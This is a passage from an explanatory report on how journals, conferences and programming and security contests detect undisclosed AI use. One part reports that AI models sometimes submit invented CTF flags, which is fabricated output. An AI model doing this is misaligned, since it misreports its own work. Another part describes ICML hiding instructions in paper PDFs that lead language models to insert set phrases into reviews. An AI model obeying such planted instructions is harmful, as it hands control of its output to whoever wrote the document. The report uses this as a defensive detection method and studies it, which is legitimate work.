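| All papers accepted at ICLR 2026 | 5,355 | 13,000 to 17,000 |
| A random 5% of papers accepted at ICLR 2026 | 268 | 670 to 840 |

Interviewing every TMLR author would take 13 to 17 people working full time. Random spot checks look more practical. A 5% chance of an interview might deter authors if failing it meant losing an accepted paper, although nobody has tested this. Organisers would need to keep the interviewers separate from the reviewers to preserve anonymous review.

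Shah and three colleagues have proposed a cheaper alternative, greCAPTCHA, in which software writes an exam about each paper. Authors submit the paper with a description of their own contribution, then answer questions under supervision. They might have to explain an unstated design choice or say when a method would fail.

In a test with 31 researchers, each took one exam about their own paper and one about an unfamiliar paper. A randomly chosen exam on a participant's own paper would score higher than a randomly chosen exam on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time (AUC 0.90). Multiple-choice questions were almost useless for telling the two apart (AUC 0.595), because participants could find the answers in the PDF. One participant had AI explain the unfamiliar paper from beginning to end but scored only 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

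According to Jiqizhixin, the lowest error rate was still about 20%, so perhaps one genuine author in five would fail, which is far too many for automatic rejection. Participants complained about rigid marking, and some could not answer questions about parts that their co-authors had written. Others worried that the exam would penalise disabled researchers and people who write English slowly. The experiment also compared authors with people who barely knew the paper. An author who had guided an AI system for weeks would know far more than those people, so the exam might not identify that author.

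TMLR has limited how much authors can submit. From July 2026, someone who submits only single-author papers can submit at most two a year, or four if they are active as a reviewer or editor. Single-author submissions had grown 13-fold in a year. TMLR now rejects 53% of papers without review, up from about 6% in 2023.

### Refusing to review AI-written papers

Some reviewers would prefer not to spend time on such papers. Hullman and Auyon Siddiq, a management scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, maintain a pledge called the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*. Reviewers who adopt it decline invitations to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated.

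Hullman and Siddiq argue that heavy use of AI prose weakens reviewers' normal assumption that authors chose each claim deliberately and are ready to defend it. A volunteer reviewer may therefore spend hours criticising an argument that no author ever considered. The pledge is meant to discourage cases like Shah's three lone authors. Hullman and Siddiq also hope that refusals will push journals and conferences to confirm authors' involvement before sending papers out for review.

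The pledge is narrower than a ban. Hullman and Siddiq concede that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and do not want editors to accept or reject papers on that evidence alone. They say reviewers should have reasonable grounds for their suspicions, but do not specify what counts as reasonable. They also warn against uploading confidential manuscripts to detectors.

Because of these limits, reviewers rely largely on their own ability to recognise AI writing. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, people who did not use language models for writing flagged about half of the human articles as AI-written. A reviewer with similar skills would turn down many human authors, especially if an invitation contained only an abstract. One refusal does little harm, because the editor can ask someone else. But if many experts in a small field misjudged the same author,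 the paper might not get a competent review.

Opponents of this approach think reviewers should judge the work, regardless of whether AI wrote it. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, Graham Harman said that a suspected AI paper usually has faults that "would lead to rejection even if a human had written it". He had recently reviewed an article in which at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms. A reviewer can reject such an article for its writing without accusing anyone of using AI.

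TMLR's standards come close to this view. Its *Acceptance Criteria* require accurate and convincing evidence for a paper's claims, and findings that some of the journal's readers would want to know. In August 2026 the editors made the requirement for clear communication explicit, explaining that current AI writing is often convoluted and full of jargon. They expected most papers written almost entirely by AI to fail this requirement for now. Such papers could pass if models learn to write more clearly. That would be the right result if the journal's only purpose is to publish sound and useful findings.

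Judging papers on quality alone is fairer to individual authors, because it cannot punish anyone for prose that merely sounds like AI. But someone has to read each paper closely enough to find its faults, and even willing reviewers can miss them, as they did in Sakana AI's workshop paper. The pledge shifts some of that work back to authors and editors, but is less accurate.

The two sides also differ over what publication is for. Universities and employers use papers to judge researchers, so a correct paper that its author cannot explain is a misleading credential. Journals also often ask authors to review other people's work, and Shah was concerned that someone who does not understand their own paper would be unlikely to review another well.

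### Machine-checked proof

In some parts of mathematics, a computer can check a result without anyone having to trust or question its author. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann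 Hypothesis*. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), also describes computer checks that confirmed the proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

A traditional referee could not have done this. Reading 17 million lines at one line per second would take about 590 eight-hour days, and understanding them would take far longer. Even the shorter version would take 21 hours at that speed. The checkers did not need to know which steps came from Alpöge and which from Claude, because that did not affect whether the proof was valid. Alpöge openly credited Claude, saying that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This was not an undetected AI submission, but the checks would have given the same result if Alpöge had hidden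 Claude's part.

People still have to confirm that a formal theorem means what its author says. A proof can be flawless but prove a weaker statement than the one claimed, or rely on an extra assumption that amounts to the conclusion. For a famous conjecture, experts can compare a fairly short formal statement with the standard one, but they have much more to examine in a new theory with hundreds of definitions.

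Most papers submitted to TMLR and ICLR could not go through this process, because their main claims rest on experiments. Lean can check a theorem about a training method, but not whether someone ran the method and reported the numbers honestly. It also cannot test what an author knows, since someone could submit a valid Lean proof and still fail every question in an interview like Shah's.

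## Peer reviews written by AI

In the cases so far, human experts judged work that AI may have made, but some reviewers now have AI write their reviews. An editor who receives three reviews treats them as three separate opinions. If two of the reviewers copied their reviews from the same chatbot, the editor unknowingly has something closer to two opinions.

A bad AI review is also hard to catch. Alex Imas, one of the two economists who tested Pangram independently, has pointed out that judging whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. At large conferences, this work would fall to the area chairs, senior committee members who each oversee the reviews of many papers.

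### The reviews at ICLR 2026

In November 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR submission, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). He offered a reward on social media for an analysis of the whole conference. ICLR publishes its reviews, so Pangram could download them all and run its detector on them.

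Pangram classed 15,899 ICLR reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). For the reviews, it used a newer model, EditLens, which sorts texts into five classes: fully human, three degrees of AI editing, and fully AI-generated.

As a control, Pangram ran EditLens on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. EditLens classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. Even if it had wrongly classed 1 in 1,000 of the 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, that would account for only about 76 of the 15,899 it put in that class, so mistakes about purely human writing cannot explain the result.

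The control is less informative about reviews that a person wrote and AI then polished, because there were none in 2022. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which five detectors, run on 50,156 reviews, often labelled such polished reviews as AI-written. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain a person's judgement that a chatbot reworded.

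Emi argues that many reviewers had also let AI judge the papers, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores and polishing alone should not change a score. But the scores may also be higher because reviewers who rely on AI are more lenient or know less about the subject. Pangram has a commercial interest because it sells the detector, and Emi's article ends by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection.

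ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Its organisers ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely AI-generated. ICLR asked the chairs to treat this as one possible sign of a poor review, much like extreme shortness, and said it would drop reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality. It did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI for the wording but made reasonable judgements.

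This policy protects honest reviewers from a detector's mistakes, but it depends on area chairs having time to recognise weak reasoning in fluent prose. ICLR's retrospective gives no count of the reviews that both detectors flagged, and makes no finding about the 15,899 on Pangram's list, which remain alleged cases.

### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had banned AI in reviewing in 2025. For 2026, it divided reviewers between two policies:

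- The conservative policy banned language models at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers.
- The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and related work, and to polish their own text. They could not ask it to assess the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

For 29% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the conservative policy, which banned LLM use in reviewing. About half the reviewers who gave a preference would accept either policy, a third preferred the permissive one and a sixth the conservative one. The organisers report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

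To enforce the ban, the organisers put hidden instructions in the PDF of each paper, telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000. Software searched the reviews for both phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instructions and was commenting on them.

This method produces very few false positives because it does not depend on writing style. If a human-written review happened to contain 10 of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both phrases drawn for that paper were among them would be (10/170,000)², or about 1 in 290 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 5,500. The organisers put it at 1 in 10,000. A text detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per review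 would be expected to wrongly flag about five of the same reviews.

The search found signs of AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. Of the reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review because they had submitted papers. ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with these authors, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the 795 reviews and entirely removed 51 reviewers because more than half of their reviews showed signs of AI use.

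These reviewers were shown to have broken the policy, but Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The penalty also affected papers that might have been sound and co-authors who had done nothing wrong. ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might lose all their papers, but a co-author has little control over how a colleague writes a review.

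The method misses far more AI use than it catches. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always. Reviewers could also find the instructions or rewrite the output, and the technique was publicly known for almost the whole review period. It would not normally detect reviewers who used AI only to polish their own notes. Agarwal and colleagues thought it might catch only the most careless users, who gave the model the PDF and pasted its answer straight into the form.

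An anonymous survey after the conference suggests that more reviewers broke the ban on AI than were caught. Of 732 respondents who said they had been under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. The hidden phrases had exposed about 5% of the reviewers under that policy, and the survey excluded those reviewers. Respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical, but they had little reason to falsely admit using AI.

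### What the two policies did to scores

Kim and colleagues tested whether the choice of policy affected papers' outcomes. Their two-stage experiment covered only some of the 24,661 submissions to ICML.

In the first, the researchers took the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth to the conservative policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest. The mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

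The second stage compared reviewers of the same paper. The researchers randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of 1,920 reviewers who had no preference, then compared scores on the 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) wrongly reports this difference as covering all 24,661 submissions.

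Voss offers two explanations: reviewers ignored the rules, or the permitted help made little difference to their evaluations. Many reviewers did break the rules. Besides those who broke the ban, 36.5% of respondents under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use, often blaming workload or unclear boundaries. In a sample of reviews from the group randomly assigned to the ban, Pangram classed only 48% as human-written.

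But it classed even fewer, 35%, as human-written in the group allowed to use AI. So the policy changed what reviewers did, and Kim and colleagues conclude that disobedience alone cannot explain the lack of an effect on scores.

A difference of 13 percentage points in AI use is still small, which limits what the experiment can rule out. If the policy affected scores only through those 13% of reviews, an average gap of 0.071 would mean that AI had raised each of their scores by 0.071/0.128, or about 0.55 points. The experiment is therefore compatible with AI moving an individual score by about half a point in either direction, which could decide a borderline paper. Survey respondents reported a much larger difference in use between the policies (91.5% against 22.5%), which would limit the effect to about 0.1 points. Which limit is closer to the truth depends on whether Pangram's estimates or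 the respondents' answers are more accurate.

The average change could also be near zero because AI made some reviewers kinder and others harsher. And the permissive policy never allowed AI to judge papers. The experiment gives some reassurance about letting reviewers use AI for reading and polishing, but it did not compare human reviews with reviews written entirely by AI.

Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher in the first comparison but not in the second, and longer reviews tended to get better ratings anyway.

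### How far AI reviewers agree with themselves and each other

When a reviewer has an AI do the whole review, the AI also chooses the score, so it matters how stable AI scores are. A University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reported in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

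Voss considers this a basic failure, but requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. If each run had a 94.5% chance of giving a paper its usual score, all ten would match only about 57% of the time (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). Human reviewers are not very consistent either. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) calculated a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027.

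Replacing the model with a newer version changes the results much more than running the same model again. Guo had twenty models review the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions on the conference's four-point scale, where a 3 or a 4 favours acceptance. The table shows the results for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Reviewer | Share of ratings favouring acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
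| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

In a larger test on 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share fell by 52 percentage points between the oldest and newest of these versions. Google's Gemini models showed a similar drop. Telling the two Opus versions to favour about 30% of papers did not help. The older one then favoured 92%, and the newer one still favoured 12%.

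The versions agreed much more closely about which papers were stronger. On 57 papers, the rankings by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73. The models differed mainly in how good a paper had to be for them to recommend it. A conference could adjust for that if it knew which model had produced each score, but it can't when reviewers don't disclose their use of AI. Two authors with equally good papers could get opposite recommendations because one reviewer used a model seven months older than the other's.

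An AI reviewer's scores can be consistent without being useful. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on 150 papers. The two most consistent changed their rating in only 5 or 6% of repeats, but one of them, like two of the less consistent reviewers, rated at least 96% of the papers a weak accept or better. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people, because the models tend to miss the same things. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues that combined reviews by eight models from different families for 1,404 conference submissions. The combined reviews still omitted 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two or three people would. When the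 models were given each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

Wei's team measured the models' agreement with human reviewers, who are sometimes wrong, and its analysis of missed weaknesses gave no credit for problems that only the models had found. AI reviewers are also easy to fool, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, so authors can raise a paper's score without improving the science.

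### Openly labelled AI reviews

AI can write very helpful reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure the researchers devised. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors usually preferred the AI reviews in blind comparisons. An AI judge might favour AI prose, so the editors' preference is the stronger evidence.

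Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. AI reviews can also contain helpful comments without reaching a reliable verdict. In Guo's study, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 gave very different scores, yet an AI check found that the papers' text supported more than 80% of the weaknesses each model listed.

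If AI reviews are useful, organisers can commission them openly. AAAI-26 added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. People still made the decisions, and they knew which review was written by AI. The US National Institutes of Health, among others, bans its reviewers from using AI. In Kim and colleagues' survey of the ICML community, 54% of respondents supported a trial of labelled AI reviews, most of them only if authors could choose whether to take part, and 30% opposed any use of fully automated reviews.

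## Code matching and supervised rooms in programming contests

Organisers of programming contests have little use for the programs they receive except as evidence of the contestants' skill, whereas a journal editor can use a good review no matter who wrote it. The judging server checks only whether a program works, so organisers need other ways to find out who wrote it.

### How hidden tests judge a program

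The European Junior Olympiad in Informatics (EJOI) *Contest Rules* describe a typical way of scoring programs on hidden tests. A program that exceeds the time or memory limit on a test gets no points for it. Each task has several subtasks, and a program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any of that subtask's tests, so failing one test can reduce the subtask score to zero. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per task and keep their best score on each subtask. If one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and a second earns 0 and 40, the contestant gets 70.

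The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams, has stricter scoring. A team gets credit for a problem only when a program passes every test (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). Each earlier failed attempt at that problem adds 20 minutes to the team's time, which decides ties.

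Passing the tests is strong evidence that a program is correct, but weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof, which covers every case. A program that fails on 5% of random inputs would still pass 50 random tests about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). Problem setters reduce this risk by choosing inputs likely to expose errors, and Codeforces contestants add more such inputs when they try to break each other's programs.

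### How code matching works

Organisers compare contestants' programs with each other to catch copying. Renaming the variables defeats a simple text comparison, so software can first convert each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of its loops, conditions and operations. Changing names or spacing does not change the tree's shape.

In September 2024, Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov published a policy that counts two matching programs as evidence of cheating unless the shared code was public before the round. The exception protects contestants who paste in standard routines. A match suggests that two programs have a common source, but it doesn't show which contestant copied the other or whether both used a chatbot.

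Code matching catches AI users only if a model gives several of them nearly the same program. If 20 contestants each submit a model's solution to one problem, and the model has five equally likely ways of writing that solution, each contestant has a 99% chance of matching at least one of the others (1 − 0.8¹⁹). With 1,000 equally likely ways, the chance is 2%. A contestant can also ask the model only for the idea and write the code without help, so there is no AI-written code to match.

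Short programs cause the opposite problem. Two honest contestants who find the same ten-line solution may write almost identical code.

Organisers could instead compare a program with the contestant's earlier work, but the structure of contest code may be a poor guide to who wrote it. In *Empirical Study of Coding Behavior Under Time Constraints in the International Olympiad in Informatics*, Azizova, Muradov and Hasanov (2026) analysed submissions to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school students, and found that a program's structure depended mainly on the task.

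They also tracked how each contestant's code changed between submissions, which they think could help organisers monitor integrity. Like a novelist's drafts, these histories can mislead. A complete rewrite may mean the contestant pasted in an AI solution or had a better idea.

### Codeforces' rule on AI

Mirzayanov's 2024 policy restricts AI during rated rounds but lets contestants use it for practice. During a round, they may have a model translate the problem statement, as long as the model doesn't summarise or interpret it. They may also use code completion for syntax and small suggestions, and have AI write routine code such as the lines that read the input.

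Under the policy, contestants may not give a model any part of the problem to get code or a description of the solution, or ask it to find the error after the server has rejected a program. This leaves the reasoning to the contestant. But software that completes a line of code can often complete the whole algorithm, and the server receives the same kind of text file either way.

When users asked how Codeforces would enforce this, Mirzayanov replied that the site also could not tell whether a contestant was working alone or with a large team. He wrote that in online contests "we cannot enforce all the rules strictly", but he hoped most people would continue to follow them.

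He also promised to adapt the policy as AI developed. A year later the ban was still in force, according to the coordinator Um_nik, who organised one of the site's large rounds in September 2025. By then, contestants were arguing mostly about enforcement. Some also questioned which outside help the rules should allow. Um_nik said web searches were still permitted, but one contestant saw little difference between searching for a known result and asking a chatbot about it.

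### From average contestant to first place

In 2024, cheating with the best AI might have given a contestant little advantage over a good human competitor. OpenAI's system finished around the middle of the field at that year's IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Two years later, AI systems were beating the world's best human contestants.

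| Contest | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic division | OpenAI | Second, behind one of 12 human finalists |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Sixth, compared with 330 human contestants |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | Solved all 12 problems, one of which no human team solved |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, both divisions | OpenAI | First |
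| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 points out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human |

AtCoder is a Japanese contest site that invites leading competitors to Tokyo for its annual finals. In the heuristic division, contestants seek the best solution they can to an open-ended problem, while the algorithmic division requires exact solutions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, but OpenAI won easily. In the algorithmic division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human.

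The winning system was stuck on two of the problems for hours, and it solved one of them only after about three hours of failed attempts. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen before.

NVIDIA's run at the 2026 IOI was unofficial, and the olympiad did not supervise it. Ficek and colleagues kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, and ran the system before the problems became public. In its standard form, the system writes up to 200 programs for a problem and submits ten that differ from each other. It uses their scores to guide the next batch, for up to five rounds. It can therefore make up to 50 submissions, the same limit as a human contestant, but choose them from up to 1,000 candidates.

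These systems entered openly, so their results are not undetected AI submissions, but they indicate how much AI could help a cheat. Minaiev said the model behind the AtCoder win was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, although the system also used extra software to apply more computing power to each problem. NVIDIA plans to release its olympiad model for anyone to download.

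Smaller models can also reach the gold threshold, which was 438.3 points at the 2025 IOI. A 30-billion-parameter model that Ficek and colleagues trained scored an average of 291 on that year's problems with one attempt at each, and 468 with repeated feedback. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28 for another model of that size. At four bits per parameter, such a model takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

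### Cheating and its effect on ratings

In Codeforces Global Round 29, Um_nik's September 2025 round, more people solved a problem worth 4,500 points than one worth 3,000. He blamed contestants who had used AI. That is an inference from the solve counts, and setters sometimes misjudge which problem is harder. But his experience as coordinator makes it more credible than an ordinary complaint.

Many honest contestants saw the high solve count, assumed that the 4,500-point problem was easy and skipped problems they could have solved. Um_nik considered this the worst effect of the cheating. Codeforces later removed many of the suspected cheaters from the results, which can restore an honest contestant's rank but doesn't make up for the time they lost.

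Cheaters who remain in the results also lower other people's ratings, because a contest rating depends on how someone places against other contestants. If a contestant would normally come 100th and 40 cheaters finish above them, they come 140th and may lose rating points without performing any worse.

It is much less clear how common this is. In a Codeforces post from around December 2025, chenhongrui wrote that seven of the top ten contestants in a recent second-division round had been caught using AI. Even if this is accurate, the top ten are a poor guide to everyone else. If only 1% of 10,000 entrants used a strong model, those 100 people would be more than enough to fill the top ten places.

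Another contestant in the discussion reported that their rating on LeetCode, a site popular with job seekers, had fallen from above 3,000 to between 2,500 and 2,600 in about a year. They were sure that cheats were the reason. They also cited a problem they had set for Codeforces, which almost 400 people had solved even though expert testers had expected it to be very hard. Two others replied that the problem was not especially difficult. The drop in rating could also have ordinary causes, such as less practice or stronger opponents. To measure the effect of cheating, researchers could check whether online ratings predict results at supervised contests less well than they did before 2023.

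### Disputed remedies

Um_nik thinks nobody can completely prevent cheating in online contests, with or without AI. He advised honest contestants to rely less on solve counts and trust their own judgement of a problem's difficulty. Many commenters on his post accepted this, but others thought Codeforces should at least make cheating harder and punish it more severely.

Around March 2026 the Codeforces user vn4k began building a tool to flag suspicious results automatically. It combines a language model's assessment of the code with the time taken to solve each problem, and would give every solution a score from −1 (certainly honest) to 1 (certainly cheating). vn4k admitted that the model recognised only obvious AI code, partly because the AI-written samples used to train it had been too simple.

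Supporters of flagging point to online chess, where sites use unusual results to choose which players to inspect more closely. A critic on Um_nik's post replied that chess gives investigators far more evidence. A game contains many moves to compare with a computer's choices, while a contest produces only a few programs. For example, a contestant might use AI only on problems they have a 50% chance of solving anyway. An honest contestant would solve five such problems in a row about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so about 310 of 10,000 honest contestants would do so by luck.

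Flagging is safest when someone examines each case before imposing a penalty. After Global Round 29, one user complained that Codeforces seemed to have removed every accepted solution that low-rated contestants had submitted to the disputed problem. Um_nik, who had not taken part in the clean-up, thought some of the methods were "very questionable" and might have produced several false positives. Others felt that no low-rated contestant could have solved the problem honestly. It is reasonable to be suspicious when a low-rated contestant solves a hard problem, but ratings measure past results, and a newcomer or someone who knows the topic well can do much better than their rating suggests.

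Identity checks, such as requiring a phone number for each account, would make penalties more effective because banned contestants would find it harder to open new accounts. However, they would not show whether an account's owner solved the problems. Opponents say that cheats would borrow a relative's number and that honest people might leave rather than hand over personal data. One user suggested making checks optional and labelling ratings as verified or unverified, so that mainly people who want to show their rating to employers would need to identify themselves.

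Monitoring software addresses the second question more directly. One contestant said an online ICPC regional in India had required teams to record their screens. Others suggested webcams or an app that locks the computer to the contest. Contestants can get around screen recording by using AI on a phone, and someone has to review webcam footage. Another suggestion was a video interview whenever a contestant's rating passes certain levels, similar to Nihar Shah's interviews with authors at TMLR. The interview would test whether the contestant has the skill the rating implies, even if the cheating left no trace.

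Problem setters could also test draft problems on several AI models and discard or change any that a model solves. This might help in an easy round if most cheaters use weaker models. But the 2026 AtCoder result suggests that it can't protect a contest from the strongest systems, because a problem they can't solve would probably be too hard for every human as well.

Um_nik opposed the idea for a different reason. He did not want to reject good problems because a model could solve them, and Codeforces did not require problems to be AI-resistant. Choosing problems for AI resistance could also change what the contest tests. The 2026 volume of *Olympiads in Informatics*, the IOI's journal, includes a proposal by Pankov and Tagaeva for tasks based on human perception, such as a sense of symmetry. Even if such tasks defeated AI, they would reward different abilities from ordinary algorithm problems.

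### Supervised rooms

Organisers of a supervised contest control what contestants can use, so they don't have to infer from the code who wrote it. Under EJOI's rules, each contestant works at an assigned computer connected to the judging server. Trying to reach any other machine counts as cheating, even with a single "ping" command, which only tests whether a computer responds.

The rules also ban phones, watches, headphones, printed notes and storage devices. Contestants who want to bring a keyboard or mouse must submit it for inspection beforehand, since a programmable one could store text. These restrictions are necessary even when contestants have no internet access, because someone could bring in a small model on a memory stick. Team leaders see the problems early to translate them, so contestants may not communicate with them until the day's contest ends.

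The 2026 IOI in Tashkent also took place in strict isolation, without phones or internet, according to Век's *Российские школьники взяли два золота и два серебра на Международной олимпиаде* (2026). Supervision can fail if a guard is careless or a contestant hides a device well, but smuggling in help under observation is still harder than opening another window during an online contest.

The main drawback of supervision is that it is hard to scale. The Tashkent olympiad had nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries and regions, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). A website that runs frequent rounds for thousands of people cannot give each of them a supervised desk. Online ratings can still be useful for practice, but employers and organisers who need to know that a person can program have good reason to prefer supervised results.

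### RITSEC 2026

Security contests have a similar problem. In a "capture the flag" contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a secret string of text, the flag, and submit it to a server. A correct flag proves that the challenge was solved, but not whether a person or an AI solved it. The person in charge of challenges at RITSEC, a university contest, describes on sylvie.fyi (2026) what happened when the organisers tried to keep AI out.

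The organisers banned the use of AI to solve challenges autonomously. Contestants could ask a chatbot to explain a general technique, such as cross-site scripting, but could not give it the challenge files or anything derived from them, so they had to analyse the problems themselves.

To enforce the ban, the organisers designed several challenges that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a model almost no time. Many teams seemed to solve one of these within ten minutes. Because the rules banned saving up flags, teams could not claim that they had found several earlier and submitted them together. The organisers used speed on these challenges to decide whom to question, but did not disqualify anyone for it alone.

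The organisers then asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. Honest teams usually explained theirs enthusiastically and had opinions about the challenges, while many others sent polished but lifeless text and AI-written scripts. The organisers disqualified teams whose explanations were blatantly AI-written. This was riskier than judging what the team understood, because someone might solve a challenge honestly and then use AI to write the explanation in a second language.

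Most disqualifications were for invented flags. When a model cannot solve a challenge, it may guess a plausible flag, which a contestant may submit without checking. The organisers considered these guesses so unlike human mistakes that they disqualified teams immediately and heard appeals afterwards. Like looking for invented references in papers, looking for invented flags catches careless users of a model but misses teams whose model found the right answer.

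The organisers considered hiding instructions for AI in the challenges but decided that any competent model would ignore them. At ICML 2026, however, most models tested followed hidden instructions to include certain phrases in a review. Models may be more likely to follow a harmless request for a phrase than an instruction that interferes with their task, but neither group of organisers tested this.

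About 800 teams took part, and the organisers disqualified just over 100. More teams may have broken the rule, because the organisers mainly examined those near the top of the scoreboard. Of the world's 50 highest-ranked teams on CTFtime, a site that tracks these contests, 36 competed and 28 of those were out by the end. The high proportion may reflect heavier AI use among strong teams, closer scrutiny of them, or both.

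One of about 20 appeals succeeded. This doesn't give a false positive rate, because most teams did not appeal and the organisers were reviewing their own decisions. The appeals also showed that some teams had not read the rules, and that in others a few members had used AI and lied to their teammates about it.

According to the organiser, employees of the AI companies Anthropic and Z.ai had entered teams on their companies' behalf. The Z.ai team identified itself when it asked to be let back in. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat. The organiser objected to companies competing against people in a contest that banned AI, but did not mind them testing models on the challenges separately.

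KalmarCTF, another 2026 security contest, let teams declare that they used little AI and listed those teams on a separate scoreboard. It did not police the declarations, but that scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. The RITSEC organiser thought this approach could work for future events and did not recommend a strict ban for most of them. RITSEC's methods had worked in 2026, but the organiser was unsure whether they would still work six months later.

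## Application limits and later penalties at research funders

Research funders have to choose between projects that nobody has carried out yet, whereas a contest server can run a program to see whether it works. Reviewers can check parts of a proposal, such as its references and the applicants' earlier publications, but not its main claim, that the project will succeed and matter, because that is a prediction. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), at least three reviewers write critiques of each application's likely overall impact, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Later events seldom show whose prediction was right, because good projects sometimes fail and many rejected ones are never carried out.

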